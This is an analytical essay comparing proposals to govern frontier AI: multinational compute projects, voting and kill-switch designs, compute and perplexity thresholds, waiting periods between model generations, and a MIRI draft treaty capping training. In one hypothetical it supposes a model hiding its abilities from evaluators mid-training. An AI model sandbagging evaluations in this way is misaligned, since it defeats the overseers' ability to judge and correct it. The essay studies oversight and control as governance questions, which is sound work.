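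- Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that the agency finds compliant.
- A partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies carries out the largest training runs.

Access to chips is the incentive to cooperate. Belfield argues that countries can't escape this dependence by stockpiling, since chips become outdated within a few years. He would have chipmakers sell their newest chips to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively, rather than ban private developers from training leading models. Once the partnership had trained a model on those chips and moved on to the next generation, it could sell or transfer the old ones to licensed companies and public bodies in member countries.

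| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | IOCCR | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state that signs | Nine founders; others, including China, can buy in | Open to all; could start with a few European states | The United States and democratic allies, without China |
| Votes | Not specified | By equity, with 52% for the United States | An executive decides; a large minority can order a halt | The United States decides after consulting allies |
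| Location of chips | One site in a neutral country, such as Singapore | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | A few remote sites | The United States |
| What members may do alone | Train with up to 10²⁴ FLOP | Train with up to 10²⁷ FLOP, or more with permission | Research below a limit that falls as algorithms improve | Train smaller models and adapt the partnership's |
| Benefits | Shared equitably among members | Profits by investment, with 10% of equity for all countries in good standing | Shared technology, and compute quotas that reflect population and need | Access for all partners, with the United States first |

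### From founding to a halted training run

In Forethought's plan, a small group of democracies first agrees on a common position, then negotiates with the United States. The group's money would once have been a strong incentive, but American companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The group has more leverage through its control of the supply chain. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's machines, for example, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. The United States could still refuse and continue alone, but Forethought thinks it might accept because it would give up little control.

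Once the treaty was in force, members would need the project's permission for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. A government could cheat by letting a national company exceed the limit in secret. A company could also train powerful models legally, since the limit is twice the size of Grok 4's run and better algorithms would make the models trained within it more capable every year. The project could lower the limit, but members with ambitious companies would have a reason to object.

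The project would then hire a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for a training run three to ten times as large as would otherwise happen. In the central case used earlier, that much extra compute gives a lead of about five to ten months. The larger run would also bring dangerous capabilities sooner. Forethought accepts this drawback because it wants a developer to be far enough ahead to stop when necessary.

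Suppose tests halfway through the run show the model hiding its abilities from its evaluators. Most of the founders want to stop, but the American government fears that China will catch up. The draft treaty lists the major decisions that need a two-thirds majority, and halting a training run isn't among them. A simple majority would decide, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could continue the run even if every other member objected. The founders could avoid this by writing conditions for a halt into the project's safety policy, which does need a two-thirds majority.

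Outvoted members would still have the kill switches, since the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to them. Forethought doesn't say whether one government could use them alone. If it could, New Zealand might stop a trillion-dollar project, or threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. If several governments had to agree, a shutdown would take longer and might not happen when members disagreed.

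The United States would also have its best opportunity to defect at this point. It could seize the data centres on its territory, disable the switches and carry on with half of the project's chips. In the central case, losing the other half would set it back by only about three months. Forethought proposes encrypting the model's weights and dividing them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. This would protect a stored model better than one in training, because the chips have to use the weights during training, and whoever holds the building might be able to copy them. The allies could stop delivering new chips and machines, but the installed chips would keep running.

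### What earlier shared projects show

Belfield and others often call a shared project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve countries founded CERN in 1954 because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any of them alone. They paid according to national income, had one vote each, and built larger machines as the earlier ones succeeded. CERN shows that states will share costly equipment for decades. But it does no military work and publishes its results, and its members kept the right to build their own accelerators.

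Intelsat is a closer comparison because satellites had commercial and strategic value, and the United States was far ahead. Eleven countries signed interim agreements in 1964 that gave the American company Comsat 61 per cent of the votes. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, limited any member to 40 per cent. So the United States shared control of a technology in which it led, and later gave up its majority. But members remained free to launch military satellites, and the Soviet Union and its allies set up their own network, Intersputnik, in 1971.

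Euratom, the European nuclear community that six countries founded in 1957, legally owns its members' civil plutonium and enriched uranium, and its inspectors check how they are used. But the treaty exempts material for defence, and France, a founding member, tested its first atomic bomb in 1960. Euratom is therefore good evidence that allies will accept joint ownership and inspections, but it gives no reason to think they will give up a military programme.

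In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines onwards. No country could have used its veto in the United Nations Security Council to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

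That failure suggests that a country that is behind will resist a deal that stops its programme while the leader keeps what it has. Forethought's plan has a similar weakness, since China would have to give up its largest training runs immediately and accept American control of the project. But the earlier offer failed at the start of the Cold War, with Stalin in power, and one case can't show that every similar offer would fail.

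Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a better guide than CERN, because the United States led it and shared the cost with allies, who received access according to their contributions. The programme ran badly late and over budget. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey, a partner, for buying a Russian air-defence system, so investing in the programme didn't guarantee a junior partner a share of the result.

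### How much compute there is to share

The European Union is preparing the largest public effort to share AI compute among countries. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large data centres where companies, universities and public bodies could train and run models. *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026) puts total funding at more than €30 billion, including up to €10 billion of public money. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion had been committed at that point.

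The full €30 billion is about $35 billion, roughly the capital cost of the data centre at New Carlisle. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

The required number of chips leads to a similar conclusion. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, up to four smaller sites must eventually have three times as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful existing "AI factory", and up to three larger sites must have at least four times as many. If the yardstick is the German supercomputer JUPITER, with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, the minimum for all seven sites is

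4 × 72,000 + 3 × 96,000 = 576,000 chips

That is a third of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, if the chips are counted as H100s. Newer chips would raise the figure, but the sites will probably not open until 2028 or 2029, and the leading companies will have grown by then.

The gigafactories will not pool their compute for one model either. Separate consortia will build them, and 18 member states have agreed to buy computing time jointly, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The hardware will still depend on American companies, since the European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

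*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that mid-sized economies could probably produce leading models for the next few years without the United States or China if they pooled their existing and planned compute, though keeping up would take far more investment. About 18 per cent of the world's AI compute, or some 3.6 million H100-equivalents, was outside the two countries at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's customs-based estimate. That is twice what OpenAI used. But American cloud companies own much of it, and Chinese developers rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, so host governments couldn't simply reassign it.

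Even if the United States gained all of that 18 per cent, its compute would grow by only a quarter, which would add about a month to its lead in the central case. Allies matter to an American-led project mainly because they have factories, researchers and electricity, and because their involvement might make the project less threatening to others.

### A club without China

A project that unites the democracies could still race with China, and with more resources than before. Belfield rules out Chinese membership because he considers the risk of espionage unacceptable, but he argues that a joint project could still reassure Beijing better than an American one. A president would find it hard to keep preparations for a surprise attack secret if allies and companies had to take part. The partners would also have to tell one another when a run was starting and how large it was, and they could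 share some of that information with China.

This might reduce the fear of a sudden attack, but not the fear of falling permanently behind. Belfield's partnership would still deny China the best chips and aim for a clear lead over it. If China concluded that all its rivals had united to keep it down, that could increase its hostility more than the partnership's openness reduced it.

Forethought's proposal would give China more. A country that stopped training leading models could use the project's AI cheaply, trade in AI products and receive a promise that members would not use AI against its sovereignty. It would also get a share of the 10 per cent of equity reserved for countries in good standing. Half of that equity is divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population, so China's free share would be about 1 per cent. China could buy more by joining, but never enough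 to outvote the United States. It has already refused American chips to become less dependent on them, and it may not accept this much dependence on an American-led project.

MAGIC would admit China from the start, which would remove the main outside competitor but bring the risk of espionage inside the project. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that every member enforce the ban on outside training and share the benefits, but that only carefully vetted researchers see the most sensitive work. China would therefore have to trust a laboratory that many of its own scientists couldn't enter.

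Including China in a weaker institution has some support. OpenAI has backed an American-led body to oversee AI, with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Such a body would leave each country's developers and chips under national control.

### Who controls the monopoly

A global monopoly would concentrate power even more than a national project. Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely than one country to become a dictatorship, because each member fears losing power to the others and will insist on checks. Forethought would also forbid the project to build an AI loyal to one country or person.

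The voting rules are a weaker check than they first appear. Forethought's main text requires major decisions to have two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty leaves out the second condition. The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Members could buy another 23 per cent, but so could companies, which get no votes. If companies bought all of it and those votes lapsed, the American share of the remaining votes would be

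52 ÷ (100 − 23) = 67.5 per cent

That is just over two thirds, so under the draft treaty the United States could take every major decision alone. Fixing its votes at 52 per cent, or restoring the condition about founders, would prevent this.

In Belfield's proposal, the United States' partners would have no formal votes. He expects them to influence the United States by raising objections and, if necessary, by withdrawing, which would deprive the project of money and supplies. The threat of withdrawal is strongest while the partners still have something the project needs. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but as Belfield notes, the United States kept them out of decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

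The IOCCR's off-switches would give smaller states power over the organisation. As a last resort, a state could attack the data centres, which would be built far from cities for that reason. These measures would protect against capture by making the project easy to stop, but they would also allow a hostile minority to paralyse it, and a mistaken alarm could lead to a military strike.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories to keep some variety in safety research, although more sites would be harder to secure. They also point out that safety work can be dangerous if it leaks. For example, a method that gets the same ability out of a smaller model could make the largest models much more powerful.

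Belfield compares a joint project with private and national ones on seven criteria. He ranks it first on five, including safety and peacefulness, but second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, but the low ranking for feasibility is hard to dispute.

### Whether there is time

The European Coal and Steel Community was set up quickly for a treaty organization, with its institutions at work by August 1952, 27 months after France proposed it in May 1950. Nuclear inspections took far longer. The IAEA began work in 1957 but agreed its model for comprehensive inspections only in the early 1970s. Even the EU's gigafactories, which need no new treaty, will take at least three years from their first announcement in February 2025 until a site opens. By contrast, Claude went on to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research within a six-month period in 2026.

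Belfield accepts that his institutions might take years or decades to build, but argues that governments can build them in stages, each useful on its own, beginning with domestic rules and a pilot data centre. However, if AI automates research within a few years, only the early stages would exist by then.

To save time, Forethought proposes starting with few members and an interim treaty, as Intelsat did. The permanent terms could be settled as late as five years after AGI arrives or in 2045, whichever comes first. By then, the country that controlled the AGI might have little reason to renegotiate.

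Forethought also expects attitudes to change suddenly if leaders come to believe that superintelligence is close, and wants a detailed plan ready by then. Having one could save months of drafting, but secure new data centres would still take as long to build. A project founded in a crisis would therefore have to start in existing data centres, which may be impossible to protect against a hostile state.

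## National rules that slow all leading developers together

One legislature can pass a national law without the treaty and new data centres that a multinational project needs. An American law would reach all five of the best-equipped laboratories at once. Each company might be willing to slow down if its rivals did the same, but none can make the others do it. A law could require them all to slow down together.

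OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November 2026 by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, complains of this problem. OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards. Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much losing ground to rivals matters. With three laboratories, each needs a certain safety gain before it accepts a month's delay, and about nine tenths of that gain is compensation for ground lost to rivals. If a law delays all three by a month, none of them loses ground and they no longer need that part of the gain.

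### Why the companies cannot simply agree

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to limit output. A promise by the leading developers not to train larger models before a certain date could look like that kind of agreement.

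Good intentions might not protect developers from antitrust law if they agreed among themselves to slow down. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that Congress had chosen competition and that an industry could not decide for itself that competition was too dangerous. It is reasonable to suspect that agreements between competitors may harm the public. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because German carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

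The ruling on engineers does not forbid all cooperation. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a technical standard against its harm to competition, so developers could probably agree on how to test a model. An agreement not to build a model is legally riskier, and no court has ruled on such a pause in AI.

Government action avoids most of the antitrust difficulty. A company that obeys a compulsory delay hasn't made an agreement with its rivals, and American law protects companies that lobby together for such a rule. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives those who take part a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.

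### The thresholds in force

The European Union, California and New York already single out the largest models by the compute used to train them. Their laws require developers to assess and disclose risks, but none caps training.

| Law | Threshold | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce "systemic risks"; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft |
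| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report when releasing a model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. With revenue above $500 million: also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state a summary of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | With revenue above $500 million: publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; register with a new state office |

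The EU's duties have applied to new models since August 2025. A developer above the threshold can argue to the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. But the duties apply to models that companies offer in Europe. A laboratory may largely escape them if it keeps its best model for its own research, which is the use that matters most in a takeoff.

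California covers internal use, but only by requiring reports. Its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model that probably took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If past trends continued, there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A conservative scenario gives 10 by the first date and 61 by the second, and an aggressive one gives 80 and 528. These figures count notable models, not developers, and treat all versions built on one base model as one.

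In the projection, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold every 18 months. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American ones, so any given number of models should exceed it about a year and a half sooner. That would put very roughly 80 models above it at the start of 2027.

A legislature could raise the compute threshold every year or define it relative to the leaders. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. A relative threshold suits a law meant to slow the leading developers because it exempts everyone else. It is less suited to a law against dangerous models, because better algorithms will let smaller developers reach today's leading capabilities with far less compute.

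### A waiting period between generations

Dario Amodei's second essay on pacing, also published on 30 November, asks Congress for much more than reports. His rules would apply to companies whose AI is at or near the most capable in existence. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles:

- Developers assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They also disclose serious incidents.
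- A government agency, or a third party that it authorises, tests and audits the models. The authorities can block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
- A model that is much more capable than earlier ones may not help improve its successors for about 60 to 90 days. The agency can extend the wait.
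- Safety and security standards rise with capability. If a model reaches a certain level without meeting the matching standard, the authorities can stop its training or deployment.

The power to block training goes beyond anything in the three laws already passed. The waiting period is even more novel because it directly targets recursive self-improvement. It would give researchers two or three months to study a model before developers could use it to help build the next one.

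The effect of a 90-day wait depends on how fast the loop is running. If a laboratory needs six months to build each generation, the wait stretches the cycle to at most nine. It matters far more in a runaway process, such as the shrinking series from the first section, in which the doublings take twelve months, six, three and so on. This assumes that each doubling requires a new model and that work on the next one stops during the wait.

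| Wait after each model | Doublings within two years | Doublings within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 | 26 |
| 60 days | 2 | 6 |
| 90 days | 2 | 4 |

Capability grows 16-fold in three years with a 90-day wait and 67 million-fold with a 14-day wait, though the second figure shows only that so short a wait hardly slows development. However short the development time becomes, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26.

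The rule would probably slow developers less than this calculation implies. Only the newest model has to wait, so people and older models could continue the research. The rule also doesn't limit how much each generation improves, so a developer might build fewer generations with larger improvements between them. It might also release many small updates and claim that none of them was "much more capable". The law would need a measure of capability to settle such disputes.

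Anthropic is trying the 14-day version on itself. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to improve future models, but it can use the model for safety and security work. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei regards this as an experiment and may lengthen the wait. A day before his essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement with the leap in its Gemini models.

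That contrast helps explain why Anthropic's own wait is so much shorter than the one it asks Congress to impose. A company that stopped all progress for 90 days on its own could lose its whole lead over its American rivals. In the central case used earlier, a 90-day pause helps a rival about as much as doubling its compute would, and a 14-day pause about as much as adding 11 per cent. The rival's actual advantage is smaller because research doesn't stop completely during the wait. If the law made every American laboratory wait, none of them would gain on the others.

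### Limits on capability, measured by perplexity

OpenAI's essay, published within hours of Amodei's, proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

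To measure capability they suggest perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. Given a long passage, the model assigns a probability *p* to each actual next token (a word or piece of a word). OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, which is

log-perplexity = −(average of ln *p* over all tokens)

A lower score means better prediction, and zero would mean the model always predicted the right token with certainty. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores on 22 November. The first and third columns of this table come from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The second column converts each score into the typical probability the model gave to the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is customary.

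| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step |
| 0.76 | 47% | A later model began answering long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | More new abilities, which OpenAI cannot name in advance |

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that better prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI, and that the techniques developers add afterwards mostly harness abilities the model already has. A limit on perplexity would have an advantage over a compute threshold because it would account for better algorithms. If a developer finds an algorithm that learns more from the same number of operations, the compute total stays the same but the model's perplexity falls. Such algorithms are one of the main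 ways automated research could speed up progress.

Mint's *Explained* lists four faults that Pachocki admits in perplexity as a measure. Laboratories use different data for training and testing, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It misses improvements made after the first phase of training, including step-by-step reasoning. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Near that minimum, a tiny fall in perplexity could mean a large jump in ability.

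The third fault, and the most damaging for a speed limit, is that scores can barely change while models improve. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all the progress between them came from later phases of training and from reasoning. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop near GPT-4's score, they could still have built most of what followed. The scores may not be strictly comparable, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens and tested on a small sample.

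Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a cap would leave. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. On that evidence, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less, because developers would put more effort into methods the cap didn't cover. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models.

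Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that crosses it. OpenAI's condition for moving past the first limit is that people can still monitor what the models are doing. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning, which he expects to become less reliable.

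The essay also relies on standards that developers share and gives governments no specific role, so it faces the antitrust problem. Elsewhere, OpenAI has asked for legislation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes a blueprint the company published in June for turning the California, New York and Illinois approaches into federal law. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, then called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national rules based on capability. The two companies' proposals could be combined, with Congress setting the limits and perplexity as one of several measures. Diario TI reports that Amodei welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure.

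### A proposed ban and a voluntary promise

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, unveiled on 23 September 2026, would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. Companies that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

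The ban's scope would depend on how it defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Press accounts describe AI that *exceeds* human ability, which is a higher bar. Under the summary's wording, a prosecutor might argue that some existing models already qualify.

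A ban on a capability is also harder to comply with than a compute threshold, because a developer knows before a run starts how many operations it will take but may not learn what the model can do until afterwards. Pachocki says that OpenAI did not foresee which abilities would appear at which score. The pause would reduce this risk while it lasted, and the agency would then monitor models at every stage. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports Casar as saying that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement.

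The bill has not become law. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described its passage as unlikely in a Republican Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. That Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse, so Sanders and Casar would have to introduce theirs again. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will then control both chambers and that their leaders support some form of AI legislation. President Trump could still veto a new bill. He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

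The United States has only a promise at federal level for now. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). The Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't exempt the companies from antitrust law.

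Altman has suggested that work on perplexity could serve the Accord's aim of common safety standards. Amodei welcomes the Accord too, but he argues that one company breaking its commitment is enough to endanger the public. Companies have little reason to slow down if their rivals can abandon the same promise without consequence.

### Who would write the rules and hold the switch

Large companies are asking for rules that they would help to write. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that only developers with many lawyers could comply, so the incumbents would shut out new competitors. He also complains that Amodei worries about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials who could switch it off. His remarks appear in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, an outlet hostile to the proposal.

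Amodei's rules would spare most small companies because they apply only near the frontier. They would start to apply to a newcomer just as it became a serious competitor, but by then it would be spending billions on chips, so the cost of lawyers would be minor. The waiting period might even help it catch up with the leaders.

Better evidence supports a different worry, that the companies will weaken the rules. Common Dreams quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, who says Anthropic has supported exactly one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now says that federal law should be a minimum which states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. He has promised to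 make legislation on his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock expects Anthropic to keep opposing strong laws, and proposes drafting the bill Amodei describes to see whether the company backs it.

Companies can also meet a rule's formal requirements without serving its purpose. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework for California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. He doubts that anyone could write requirements for risk reports that would stop a determined company from gaming them.

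Le Pogam's second complaint, about officials, applies more to some of the five principles than to others. An agency that can block any model it considers unsafe could favour one company or punish another. A fixed waiting period leaves the agency much less discretion, although Amodei's version lets it extend the wait. Amodei wants clear procedures for any order to block a model, and courts could review those orders. Tighter procedures would make abuse harder but would also slow the agency's response to real dangers.

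### Too weak, or too costly against China

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the waiting periods are too short. He says nothing in Amodei's proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The arithmetic partly supports him, since four to six generations a year is still very fast if each is a large improvement. In that case, the agency would have to use its power to extend the wait.

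A deeper objection, from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, is that scientists can't reliably tell whether a model will be dangerous, so a regulator that judges models one by one will approve some dangerous ones. The companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. This is a strong argument against relying on tests. It is weaker against a waiting period, which applies whether or not anyone has found a fault, but waiting helps only if researchers can learn something useful in that time. Westover and Sheffield would rather halt dangerous development altogether.

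Trump and others object that strict American rules would let China catch up. A full 90-day stop would use up a quarter to half of the six- to 12-month lead that Amodei estimates. With two new generations a year, the stops could add up to six months every year.

Amodei answers that the United States has room for some caution if it also holds China back. He supports three bills on exports of chips and chipmaking tools, and wants to cut off Chinese access to foreign data centres. China's developers might also slow down somewhat without being made to. If they stay close partly by copying American models, as Anthropic claims, slower American progress would give them less to copy. If they caught up, however, they could continue at full speed while American law slowed their American rivals, unless Beijing imposed a similar limit.

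## An international cap on training

If one agreement capped training in both the United States and China, neither country would have to fear that its restraint was helping the other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a full draft of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's founder and its president argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction.

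Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, some other developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The AI Futures Project also concludes that national rules would gain too little time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the group's estimate that Amodei's 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China.

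### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft sets three limits on training and one on where people may keep chips:

| Limit | Figure | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may use more than this to train a new model |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may use more than this to train an existing model further |
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Anyone who uses more than this needs approval and must accept monitoring |
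| Covered chip cluster | 16 H100-equivalents, or 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory | Anyone with a larger cluster must keep it at a monitored site |

The Strict Threshold is a five-hundredth of the compute xAI used to train Grok 4. Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. Even so, some capable models are only slightly above it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴.

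The limit on further training stops developers from getting around the cap by continuing to improve an old model instead of starting a new one. Developers already have models trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and much recent progress has come from the later phases of training.

Companies could still use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to train smaller models for particular purposes, but only with techniques on an approved list. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method, they would have evidence that somebody had been doing forbidden research. Below 10²² FLOP, developers would need no permission.

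The limit of 16 chips is meant to leave ordinary people alone. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The limit also makes secret training slow. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would reach the Strict Threshold after

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

They would reach the Monitored Threshold in 18 days, so the draft gives much better protection against large secret runs than against small ones.

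The member states would have to find existing chips as well as track new ones. New production will eventually far exceed today's stock, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. They also don't think voluntary registration would work, because Washington and Beijing would each suspect the other of hiding chips. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Members would send these chips only to monitored sites and would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement.

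An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues want few members so that the council can change the rules quickly. But any new decision needs consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the technical body that carries out the agreement. This is a serious weakness if the council has to lower the limits regularly, because either government could block each reduction.

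Enforcement would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, members could take stronger action to disrupt the forbidden work. Scher and colleagues include this option because inspections can expose secret cheating but can't stop a government that breaks the rules openly. Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so other members don't have to prove intent. This gives them a clearer reason to act than under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, where each state must judge for itself when a rival has gone too far.

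### How a cap erodes

A cap on operations works only while dangerous models need more operations than the cap allows. If a dangerous model needs G times the capped amount, and better algorithms reduce that need by a factor r every year, the cap stops working after

years = log G ÷ log r

| Compute needed for a dangerous model | r = 3 | r = 6 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the cap | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
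| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The three rates come from the estimates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, and the highest applies to developers catching up with existing models. Under the MIRI draft, people could still use existing models trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so developers working below the cap would be catching up with those models. The lower rates fit better if a dangerous model would have to be more capable than any existing model.

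Lowering the cap every year would solve only part of the problem, because better algorithms also make unmonitored chips more useful. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then after two years 16 H100s could do in less than seven months what would have taken them five years at the start. The limit on the size of unmonitored clusters would therefore have to fall too. Eventually home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

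They therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. Steady progress would give some warning that the agreement was failing, but a sudden advance might not. They cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Researchers might also find an entirely different way to build AI that needs few chips, or no specialised ones. The draft would forbid research that moves towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, but would allow work on specific applications such as self-driving cars.

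Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". It would stop useful work along with dangerous work, since a method that makes a chatbot cheaper to train also weakens the cap. Governments would have to keep track of individual scientists and question them about their work. Scher and colleagues also concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining so that it doesn't cover things like spellcheckers.

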